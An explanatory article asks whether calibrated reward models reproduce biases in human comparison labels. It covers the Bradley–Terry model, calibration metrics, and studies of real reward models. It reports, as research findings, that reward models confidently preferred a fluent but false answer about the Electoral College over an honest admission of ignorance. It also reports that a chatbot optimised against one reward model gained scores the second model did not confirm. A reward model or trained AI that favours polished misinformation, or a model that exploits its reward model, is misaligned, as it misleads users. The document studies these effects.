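# Do calibrated reward models reproduce the biases in human comparison labels?

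## How does a reward model turn human comparisons into probabilities?

A reward model, also called a preference model, is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of AI responses, so that the gap between two scores predicts which response people will prefer. They then use the scores to train a language model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to pick among its answers. People's choices reflect biases as well as opinions. For example, they may favour longer or more flattering answers. A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities it predicts for these choices match how often people make them. The question is whether a calibrated model reproduces the biases along with the opinions.

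*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari-playing programs before it was used on chatbots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. Language poses the same difficulty, because nobody has a formula for a good answer even though most people can tell a better answer from a worse one.

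### What an annotator records

In the basic task, an annotator, often a paid contractor, sees a prompt and two responses and chooses one. The recorded choice is a comparison label. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used a chat window in which a person wrote to the model, got two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one.

Some teams ask labelers for more than a choice between two responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five- and eight-point scales running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers often reduce the answers to a plain winner before training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that contractors for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, ranked between four and nine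 responses to a prompt. The researchers then split each ranking into all its pairs, which makes 6 comparisons from four responses and 36 from nine.

Winning such a comparison shows only that a response was preferred to the other one. As Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong, and the label then records which one looked less wrong.

### From scores to probabilities

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The most common one, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

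P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. With a two-point lead, it is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%.

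The difference between two scores is the log-odds that people prefer the first response. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score difference of 1 therefore means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%, and a difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to a 64% win rate, or a difference of about 0.58 on a reward model's scale.

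The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers can therefore choose where to put zero. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero. The shift can even vary from prompt to prompt, since annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so a poem that scores 4 is not necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 1. The spread of the scores does affect the probabilities. Doubling every score leaves the same response ahead in each pair but raises a prediction of 73% to 88%.

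*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of sufficient conditions for annotators' choices to follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose that every response has a fixed value, and that each annotator adds a personal deviation to it and picks whichever response comes out higher. If the difference between the two deviations follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, then the share of annotators who choose A is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. (A Gaussian curve leads to a slightly different formula, Thurstone's.) Centring on zero means that the deviations favour neither response across the whole pool of annotators. A shared bias towards long answers would violate this condition, but it could not be detected from the choices alone, because a shifted curve produces the same choices as a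 zero-centred curve with a different pair of values.

The data are also sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public contest between chatbots, in which 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times. In a typical preference dataset, each response is compared only once, with one other response. The network has to infer scores from what the texts have in common with other texts, because nobody observes how often people prefer one response to the other in a single pair. A prediction of 73% can therefore be checked only across many pairs that received about the same prediction.

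### The training loss

Training starts from a language model with an added output for the score, and adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons

The loss on each pair is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, with the sign reversed. Statisticians call this the negative log-likelihood of the labels. If the model gave 88% to the response that the annotator chose, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator chose the other response, to which the model gave 12%, the loss is 2.13. If the model gave each response 50%, the loss is 0.69 whichever one the annotator chose.

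Each label records only which response won, but the average loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the frequency of the labels. For example, if the model cannot tell 100 pairs apart, it predicts the same probability q for A in each. If annotators chose A in 70 of them, the average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is 0.69 at q = 50%, 0.61 at 70%, 0.76 at 90% and 1.39 at 99%. The minimum is at exactly 70%, where a small increase in q lowers the total loss on the 70 pairs by as much as it raises the total loss on the other 30. The model predicts 70% when its score for A is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than its score for B.

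This is a special case of a general result. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews penalties that a forecaster can minimise, on average, only by stating the true probabilities. The logarithmic penalty is one of them, and minimising it amounts to maximum likelihood estimation. The "true" probabilities are those of the process that generated the data. In a preference dataset, that process is annotators making choices, so the quality of the responses affects the loss only through its effect on those choices.

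The result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the right probabilities, conditions that real training runs don't fully meet. When the InstructGPT researchers shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each response appeared in several closely related comparisons. They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from each prompt in the same batch. Christiano and colleagues changed the probability formula to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, so no prediction could rise above 95%.

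### What developers do with the scores

In RLHF the score becomes the reward. The process begins with a base policy, the language model as it stands before this stage. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, gives the full reward as

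R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the response, and π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives to that response. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the base policy, and β sets its price. It preserves some variety in the output, and it keeps the responses close to the kind on which the reward model was trained.

Best-of-N selection is simpler and does not change the language model. The developer draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model therefore does not strictly need the Bradley–Terry form. In reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the size of the differences also matters, because the algorithm weighs score against drift. Doubling every score leaves the best-of-N winner unchanged, but in reinforcement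 learning with the same β it moves the trained model further from its base.

The method works well when judged by annotators' choices, which are themselves comparison labels. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, 85% of the time.

### What the labels are meant to stand for

Developers collect labels as a proxy for a target preference, such as the verdict of a careful and informed judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual assumption that a stable target exists, each label is a noisy sample of it, and the noise averages out with enough labels.

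Projects differ in whose judgement they target. The summarisation researchers defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired annotators because they could not do all the comparing themselves. Researchers on an earlier project had reported that their annotators gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought fairly poor. The summarisation team trained its annotators closely, and they agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. For InstructGPT, the target was closer to the user's intention, which the contractors had to guess from the prompt. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. So even in carefully run projects, two people choose differently on roughly a quarter of the pairs, and the reason cannot be inferred from the agreement rate alone.

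Random noise is one reason comparison labels disagree. For example, a tired annotator might mean to click on the left-hand answer but click on the right-hand one. These mistakes don't favour any particular kind of response. They pull the label frequencies towards 50%, which shrinks the score differences, but as long as they are not too common, the better response still wins more often than not. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts inattention and unclear guidelines as sources of random noise, and recommends fixing the mistakes or the instructions.

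Better instructions may not remove real disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other 53, and annotators with different tastes choose differently without any of them being wrong. In the two datasets the paper examined, which had several annotators per pair, preferences diverged in 39% and 24% of the pairs. Most of the disagreements came from things like level of detail, format or an ambiguous prompt. Developers often settle such cases by majority vote, so a three-to-one split enters the data as a plain win. The reward model then fits how often the majority prefers a response rather than how often individual people do.

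Systematic bias is a departure from the target that correlates with some feature of the response. Suppose a user asks when a treaty was signed. One answer confidently gives the wrong year, and the other gives the right year but suggests checking it. An annotator who does not look up the date picks the confident answer, and so do most of the others. Hiring more annotators of the same kind does not remove the bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about stress, which they suspect shifts what annotators reward. If the shift is consistently in one direction, it survives averaging even when the annotators work independently. They propose this effect of stress as a hypothesis and do not demonstrate it, but averaging cannot remove any bias that annotators share.

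In real data these causes overlap. Annotators can disagree about how long an answer should be while still favoring long ones as a group. Some may have had no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that, on questions of value, people often form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording or order of presentation brings to mind. In their analysis, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points out of 100. If the inconsistency had been pure noise, leaving them out would have moved the averages much less. The result also casts some doubt on the idea of a stable target, at least for contested questions, though the idea is safe enough for factual errors such as a wrong date.

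Annotators may have chosen A in 70 of the 100 pairs for different reasons. A careful judge might have chosen A every time, in which case the other 30 labels are mistakes. People's tastes might divide 70 to 30. Or the judge might have judged the responses equally good, and annotators favored A because it was longer. In all three cases, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 70% probability for A, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.85. A match between the model's predicted probabilities and the labels therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct.

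## How does calibration differ from accuracy?

Researchers test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which are pairs of responses that annotators labelled but that were not used to train the model. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, notes that RLHF researchers commonly call this number the win rate. Accuracy does not depend on the size of the score difference. If annotators chose response A, the model's prediction counts as correct whether it gave A a probability of 51% or 99%.

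Calibration concerns the percentages themselves. It is perfect if people prefer A in a share p of all the pairs for which the model predicts a probability p:

P(A preferred | prediction = p) = p, for every p

Few pairs receive exactly the same prediction, so researchers group the predictions into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compare averages within each bin. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this method.

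### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose every pair compares a response from a newer chatbot, A, with one from an older chatbot, B. Half the prompts are about cooking, where people favour A 90% of the time, and half are about law, where they favour A 60% of the time. Model X predicts a probability of 0.9 that people will favour A in the cooking pairs and 0.6 in the law pairs. Model Y predicts 0.99 for every pair, and model Z predicts 0.75 for every pair. All three models always score A higher, so each agrees with the human label in 90% of the cooking pairs and 60% of the law pairs, for an overall accuracy of 75%.

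A reliability diagram plots the average prediction in each bin against the frequency with which people preferred A. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Model X has points at 0.9 and 0.6, and model Z has one at 0.75, all on the diagonal. Model Y is overconfident because its only point, with a prediction of 0.99 and a frequency of 0.75, is well below the diagonal. Guo and colleagues warn that such a diagram does not show how many predictions fall in each bin, so a large gap may involve only a few pairs. The diagrams in *RewardUQ* address this by giving fuller bins a stronger colour.

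The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |freq_m − conf_m|, summed over the bins m

Here n_m is the number of pairs in bin m, n is the total number of pairs, freq_m is the share of the bin's pairs in which people preferred A, and conf_m is the average prediction in the bin. Models X and Z have an ECE of 0. Model Y has all its pairs in one bin, so its ECE is |0.75 − 0.99|, or 0.24.

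The ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. If a model predicts 0.6 for cooking and 0.9 for law when the true frequencies are the reverse, its error in narrow bins is 0.3. In a single bin from 0.5 to 1, its average prediction and the observed frequency are both 0.75, so the measured error is zero. Very narrow bins can show error even when a model is perfectly calibrated, because each one holds few pairs. In a bin of 20 pairs with a true frequency of 70%, chance alone shifts the observed frequency by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Dimitriadis and Gneiting (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, recommend letting an algorithm choose the bins, which at least means the researcher doesn't choose them.

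### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the label, where the label y is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if the annotator chose B:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower score is better. Model Z predicts 0.75, so its squared error is 0.25² when people choose A and 0.75² when they choose B. Its average score is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625, or 0.1875. Model X scores 0.165 and model Y scores 0.245. Predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest score on average, as it does with the logarithmic loss used in training.

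The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap between prediction and frequency, so it resembles the ECE with squares in place of absolute values. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's frequency and the overall frequency, which here is 75%. It is large when the model separates pairs on which people largely agree from pairs on which they are split. Uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the overall frequency. It depends only on the labels, and no model can reduce it. (The split is exact if all the predictions in a bin are equal.)

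| Model | Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 and 0.6 | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| Y | 0.99 | 75% | 0.24 | 0.0576 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.245 |
| Z | 0.75 | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability", although a high value means poor calibration. Dimitriadis and Gneiting call the first two parts "miscalibration" and "discrimination".

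*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that the uncertainty part equals the score of a forecaster who always predicts the overall average. A useful forecast should beat that score. Model Y's score of 0.245 is worse than the 0.1875 it would have received by always predicting A's overall win rate.

Resolution should be read together with the calibration term. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution does not depend on whether predictions point in the right direction, so a classifier that is wrong every time has the highest possible resolution. The model that swaps cooking and law has the same resolution as model X, 0.0225, but its calibration term is 0.09 and its Brier score is 0.255, the worst of the four.

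Model X still scores 0.165, although its probabilities are exactly right. The remaining error comes from disagreement among people. When 60% of them prefer A, no model can predict from the text alone whether the next annotator will prefer A.

### Rescaling changes calibration and leaves accuracy alone

In the Bradley–Terry model, model X's predictions correspond to score differences of about 2.2 for cooking and 0.4 for law. If a developer doubles every score, the predictions become 99% and 69%. The same response still scores higher in every pair, so accuracy stays at 75%, but the model is now overconfident and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.09. Halving the original scores instead makes the model underconfident, with predictions of 75% and 55% and an ECE of 0.10.

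Developers can repair calibration after training by rescaling the scores. In temperature scaling, they divide all the scores by one constant, chosen to fit a separate set of labels. Platt scaling, which is slightly more general, turns a score difference z into σ(az + b), with a and b fitted to the labels. For pairs of responses, b should be zero, since otherwise the probabilities of "A beats B" and "B beats A" would not add up to 1. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often the most effective of the methods they compared on image and document classifiers. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' conversations with chatbots, fits a and b on half of a benchmark and measures the ECE on the other half. The result therefore describes the rescaled scores, and the raw scores could be much less well calibrated.

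Rescaling a model's scores cannot add information. Model Y gives A a lead of 4.6 points in every pair. Dividing its scores by 4.2 lowers the prediction to 75%, which turns model Y into model Z. Dividing by a different constant would not turn it into model X, because model Y gives A the same lead in cooking pairs as in law pairs.

Training can move accuracy and calibration in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes. The deeper network was more accurate but much more overconfident. During one training run, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its logarithmic loss on the test images got worse. They attribute this to the network becoming more confident, which can still lower its training loss once it classifies almost all its training examples correctly. Reward models train on the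 same kind of loss, so the same thing can happen to them.

Poor calibration does no harm in best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the scores. As Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know*, calibration matters when someone uses the value of a score, for example to decide whether a prediction is certain enough to act on.

### Disagreement limits accuracy

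In the cooking and law example, no model can exceed 75% accuracy. A is the more popular response in every pair, so the best strategy is to always pick A, which is wrong whenever an annotator prefers the other response.

Real datasets have similar ceilings on accuracy. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) report the average share of annotators who sided with the majority in several datasets: 63% in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. A model that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore agree with only 63% of the individual votes in MultiPref. An accuracy of 62% would be close to the best possible on that dataset but poor on the Reddit summaries.

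The same is true of images. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare AI-generated posters, logos and other designs. Their paper, *TASTE*, estimates the ceiling for a single rater at 74.1%. A small network trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, about 13 points below that ceiling. Comparing it with 100% would overstate the shortfall as 39 points.

Random label errors affect accuracy and calibration differently. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the training labels in four public preference datasets. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. In the cooking and law example, the same noise would turn a frequency of 90% into 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, and a frequency of 60% into 54%. The added noise improved calibration on one of the datasets,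 where the ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the original model had been overconfident.

### A calibrated model can be uninformative

Model Z is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish easy pairs from contested ones. Similarly, a weather forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) formally describes such a forecast as having no resolution and a Brier score equal to its uncertainty component. Park and colleagues make a related criticism of the ECE, which drops to zero if a model returns the dataset's average for every input.

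An ECE therefore means little unless it is reported with a measure such as accuracy or the Brier score. However, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy among the reward models on a public benchmark.

### When the chosen response always comes first

Preference datasets usually store each comparison as a chosen response followed by a rejected one. If a researcher measures calibration by checking how often the first response won, every label is 1, so the observed frequency is 100% in every bin, whatever the model predicted.

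ECE is misleading when the chosen response is always placed first, because every label is then 1. Suppose model X is tested on 100 pairs, 50 about cooking and 50 about law. Annotators chose A in 45 of the cooking pairs and B in 5, so with the chosen response first, the model predicts 0.9 for the 45 and 0.1 for the 5. In the law pairs, it predicts 0.6 for 30 and 0.4 for 20. Model X is perfectly calibrated, but its ECE is 0.33. Model Z is also perfectly calibrated, and its ECE is 0.375. Model Y is overconfident, yet its ECE of 0.255 is the lowest of the three.

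When every label equals 1, the ECE formula reduces to 1 minus the average probability the model gave the chosen response. A developer can lower that number by inflating the scores. Doubling model X's scores would damage its calibration but lower the false ECE from 0.33 to 0.29.

Shen and colleagues fix this by entering every pair twice, the second time with the responses in reverse order, so a prediction of p becomes 1 − p and a label of 1 becomes 0. In the example, the 5 cooking pairs with a prediction of 0.1 and a label of 1 gain copies with a prediction of 0.9 and a label of 0. The bin at 0.9 then holds 50 entries, 45 of them with a label of 1, so the frequency is 90%, which matches the prediction. The ECE returns to 0 for models X and Z and to 0.24 for model Y.

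Another solution is to record only the probability of whichever response the model rates higher, and count how often that response won. Shen and colleagues note that this gives the same overall ECE, but the predictions then range only from 0.5 to 1. Reliability diagrams may therefore show the full range or only half of it, and sometimes a half is missing because of how the data is stored. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, explains that its diagrams cover half the range because the dataset always puts the preferred item second, which makes every label 1.

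With flipped copies included, the diagram is symmetric about its centre, and overconfidence appears as a curve that is too flat, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Each pair contributes one label of 1 and one of 0, so the overall frequency is always 50% and the uncertainty part of the Brier score is always 0.25. Resolution rises to offset the change in uncertainty, leaving the Brier score the same. Model Z's resolution is now 0.0625 because it distinguishes A from B. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair, so its ECE is 0 even though it gives no information about which response is better.

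### What averages can hide

Model Z passes the calibration test because the test pools cooking and law pairs that received the same prediction, and only their average has to match. Thies and colleagues study this kind of pooling for predictions with several possible outcomes and distinguish weak from strong calibration.

Their example is a forecaster who gives probabilities for sun, rain and snow. On some days the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and on an equal number of other days they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose it rains on 20% of the first group of days and on 40% of the second. A test of weak calibration checks one outcome at a time, so it pools all the days with a 30% chance of rain. The forecaster passes because it rained on 30% of them. A test of strong calibration pools only the days with the same complete forecast, so the forecaster fails because neither group had rain on 30%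 of its days.

With only two outcomes, weak and strong calibration are the same, because a 70% chance for A implies a 30% chance for B. They differ when a reward model ranks three or more responses. Thies and colleagues construct a case in which all six possible orders of three items are equally likely, but a model gives a probability of 1/3 to one order, 1/3 to its exact reverse and 1/12 to each of the other four. For any two of the items, the model correctly predicts that each has a 50% chance of ranking higher, so its pairwise predictions are perfectly calibrated even though its probabilities for all six complete rankings are wrong. Thies and colleagues also prove that good calibration on pairs does not guarantee it on full rankings even for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings.

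Pooling can hide errors related to a bias such as length, even when each comparison has only two responses. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that response A wins in each of 200 pairs. A wins 80 of the 100 pairs where it is the longer response and 60 of the 100 where it is the shorter one. A wins 70% of the pairs overall, so the expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that the model is off by 10 percentage points in each group. Calculating the ECE separately for each group would show it.

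### Matching the annotators pair by pair

Halpern and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call pairwise calibration. The target is the fraction of annotators who prefer A in each particular pair. The predictor is an ensemble, meaning a group of reward functions with weights that add up to 1, and its prediction is the total weight of the functions that score A higher. If three out of four equally weighted functions score A higher, the prediction is 75%. The error is

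average over pairs of (weight of the functions that prefer A − fraction of annotators who prefer A)²

The formula squares the gap in each pair before it takes the average, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel. An ensemble that gives A 75% in all the cooking and law pairs, as model Z does, has an ECE of 0. But it is off by 0.15 in every pair, so its pairwise error is 0.0225, which is exactly the resolution that model X has and model Z lacks.

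Halpern and colleagues want the ensemble to represent people with different tastes. A developer could train one language model on each reward function, then offer users several answers or let them choose the model that suits them. Each function is used only to rank answers, so a single function always predicts 0 or 1. In the cooking and law example, the lowest error a single function could reach is 0.085. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four functions had lower error than any single function could reach, and the gains levelled off at around six functions.

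A single reward model can still match the annotators. For example, the Bradley–Terry formula converts Model X's score differences into exactly the right probabilities. The limit applies because Halpern and colleagues discard the size of those differences, which suits their purpose of training separate language models.

Their standard also requires several annotators per pair, which most preference datasets lack. Even with several, the votes give only a rough estimate of how many people prefer each response. If 70% of all possible annotators prefer A, the closest four of them can come to that is a 3–1 split, so even a perfect ensemble would appear to be wrong. The members of a well-calibrated ensemble also may not correspond to real groups of people, because infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences produce the same fractions.

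### Other meanings of "calibration"

Papers on reward models also use "calibration" for several other things. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports a "miscalibration rate", which is the share of pairs in which a model prefers a different response from the majority of three human judges. This is an error rate and doesn't use predicted probabilities. Models X, Y and Z would all score 0, since they always pick the majority's favourite. The paper's average miscalibration of about 39% for reward models means that the models disagreed with the majority on about 39% of the pairs, on average.

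Some researchers use "calibrate" to mean estimating how much of a reward is due to a response's length and subtracting that part. This corrects for bias, but it can make the ECE worse if the annotators who labelled the test data favoured long answers.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated reward" to mean a response's rank within a prompt, measured as the probability that it outscores a random response from the base policy to the same prompt, with ties counting as half. A response that beats 80 out of 100 such responses has a calibrated reward of 0.8. The reward model's scores determine which response wins, so this step uses no human labels.

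Finally, many studies examine whether language models express the right amount of confidence in their own answers. A chatbot is calibrated in this sense if it is correct 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. This standard depends on whether the answers are true, not on human preferences. Park and colleagues use a similar standard for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution to, for example, a mathematics problem. They call such a model calibrated if the partial solutions it scores at 70% go on to reach the correct answer 70% of the time.

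## How well calibrated are real reward models, and to what?

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic reported an early measurement of calibration in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on crowdworkers' choices between chatbot replies. They then compared the models' predicted probabilities with held-out choices from the same pool of workers.

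The workers did two tasks. In one, they asked the chatbot for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The main experiments used about 140,000 of these comparisons. To measure calibration, the researchers held back 35% of them for testing, roughly 49,000 pairs, instead of their standard 5%.

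The pairs were grouped by the difference between the two replies' scores, and the win rate of the higher-scoring reply was measured in each group. For models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, this rate followed the Bradley–Terry curve very closely. Models trained on both kinds of comparison were slightly underconfident, meaning that the higher-scoring reply won a little more often than the scores implied.

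The fit was measured only on comparisons where workers reported more than the weakest level of preference, because the researchers discarded the rest. Those near-ties would presumably have split close to 50–50, so the same scores might look overconfident if they were included. The fit also depends on what workers were asked to judge. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other task, since a helpful answer to a dangerous request is often harmful. A model can therefore be very well calibrated about which reply is more helpful and still predict poorly which is safer.

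### From calibration to trust

Bai and colleagues cared about calibration because they planned to use the scores as a reward. They wrote that because the scores were well calibrated, developers can trust them to "faithfully encode" the probability that humans will prefer a given response. They limited this claim to responses that resemble the training data, chatbot users who resemble the crowdworkers, and scores within the range that the calibration study covered.

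Most of the data came from US-based crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and when the team reviewed its workforce, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the comparisons. The team selected workers for the quality of their conversations and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When it later checked their choices, Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% on the earlier summarisation project. The scores therefore encode these workers' preferences, and a careful judge might choose differently in many of the pairs.

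The scores also became less reliable at the top of the range. When the researchers kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They give three reasons: good replies may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. The third reason doesn't imply miscalibration, because a calibrated model also gives near-even odds when scores are similar.

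A second experiment tested reward models under optimisation. The researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then optimised a chatbot against the first model while also scoring it with the second. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave the chatbot higher average scores than the second did, so part of the apparent improvement was specific to the first model. But both halves came from the same workers, and a bias running through all the labels would have affected both models alike, so this experiment could not have exposed it.

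### An independent test

Bai and colleagues also tested their reward models against a standard of good behaviour other than the workers' choices. They used comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written earlier to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each with a designated better response. The reward models picked that response 86% of the time. Another research group had reported that people averaged 75% on the same set.

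Three of the errors stood out because the model was confident. In each case the better response was an admission of ignorance, and the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better response is an apology for not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web. The reward models strongly preferred the other response, a fluent explanation of the Electoral College that gives the total number of electors as 270 (it is 538) and the number of votes needed to win as at least 250 (it is 270).

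The crowdworkers may have rewarded polish over accuracy, and the models may have learned to do the same. The researchers suggest instead that the misleading answers may have been unfamiliar to the reward models, because people wrote those answers and the models had trained only on text from language models. The paper does contain some evidence for the first explanation. The team did not expect crowdworkers to check facts, and noticed that they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Showing the three pairs to the crowdworkers would help to separate the two explanations. If most of them also chose the polished answer, the labels would be the more likely cause.

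On about 320 pairs from the test set, the team compared the choices of the researchers, the crowdworkers and the reward model. The model agreed most with the crowdworkers, as it was trained to do. But the largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, possibly because training on many people's choices averages out some of their individual mistakes. With only 320 pairs, though, chance moves an agreement rate by nearly three percentage points in either direction. The researchers also suspected that the sample was poor, since the model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set.

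### Votes and answer keys

In Bai and colleagues' paper, the calibration test uses human votes as its target, while the independent test uses an answer key, in which the benchmark's designers have decided which response is better. Suppose annotators split 70–30 on every pair, and a reward model always predicts 70% for their favourite. The model is perfectly calibrated to the votes. If the favourite is always the correct response, the model is underconfident by 30 percentage points against the answer key. If the favourite is correct in only 70% of the pairs, the model is perfectly calibrated to both the votes and the answer key, even though it prefers the wrong response in the other 30%.

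People's votes can split because their tastes differ, but a benchmark's answer key is fixed. A prediction of 70% on a benchmark therefore means only that the model should be right on 70% of such predictions.

More recent studies mostly use answer keys. One of them, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), has a language model rate each response from 1 to 9. The table shows where each study's training labels came from and what it used to measure calibration.

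| Study | Source of the training labels | Reference for calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers' choices | Held-out choices from the same pool |
| Shen and colleagues | UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels | Answer key of RewardBench |
| Thies and colleagues | Varies, since the models come from a public leaderboard | Answer key of RewardBench 2 |
| *RewardUQ* | Three public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback | Answer key of RewardBench |
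| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Two public preference datasets, with added quality labels in one version | Quality labels checked by GPT-4o and people |
| *WildReward* | An AI model's reading of users' follow-up messages | Answer key of RM-Bench |

Only the first study compares predictions with new human votes. For their calibration result, Shen and colleagues trained the model on AI labels and tested it against an answer key, so neither step used human comparison labels.

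### Adding noise on purpose

Accuracy and confidence were only loosely connected in the label-flipping experiments of Shen and colleagues. They flipped a random share of the training labels in four datasets and trained four models on each, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. The datasets were Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons, UltraFeedback, votes from a public chatbot arena run by the research group LMSYS, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety.

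They describe accuracy as unaffected until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels, which fits some of the datasets better than others. With 30% flipped, every model trained on UltraFeedback or the arena votes kept at least 92% of its peak accuracy, but one 7-billion-parameter model kept only 79% of its peak on Anthropic's data. Guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so a model with a peak of 70%, for example, would fall to about 55% and lose most of its advantage over guessing.

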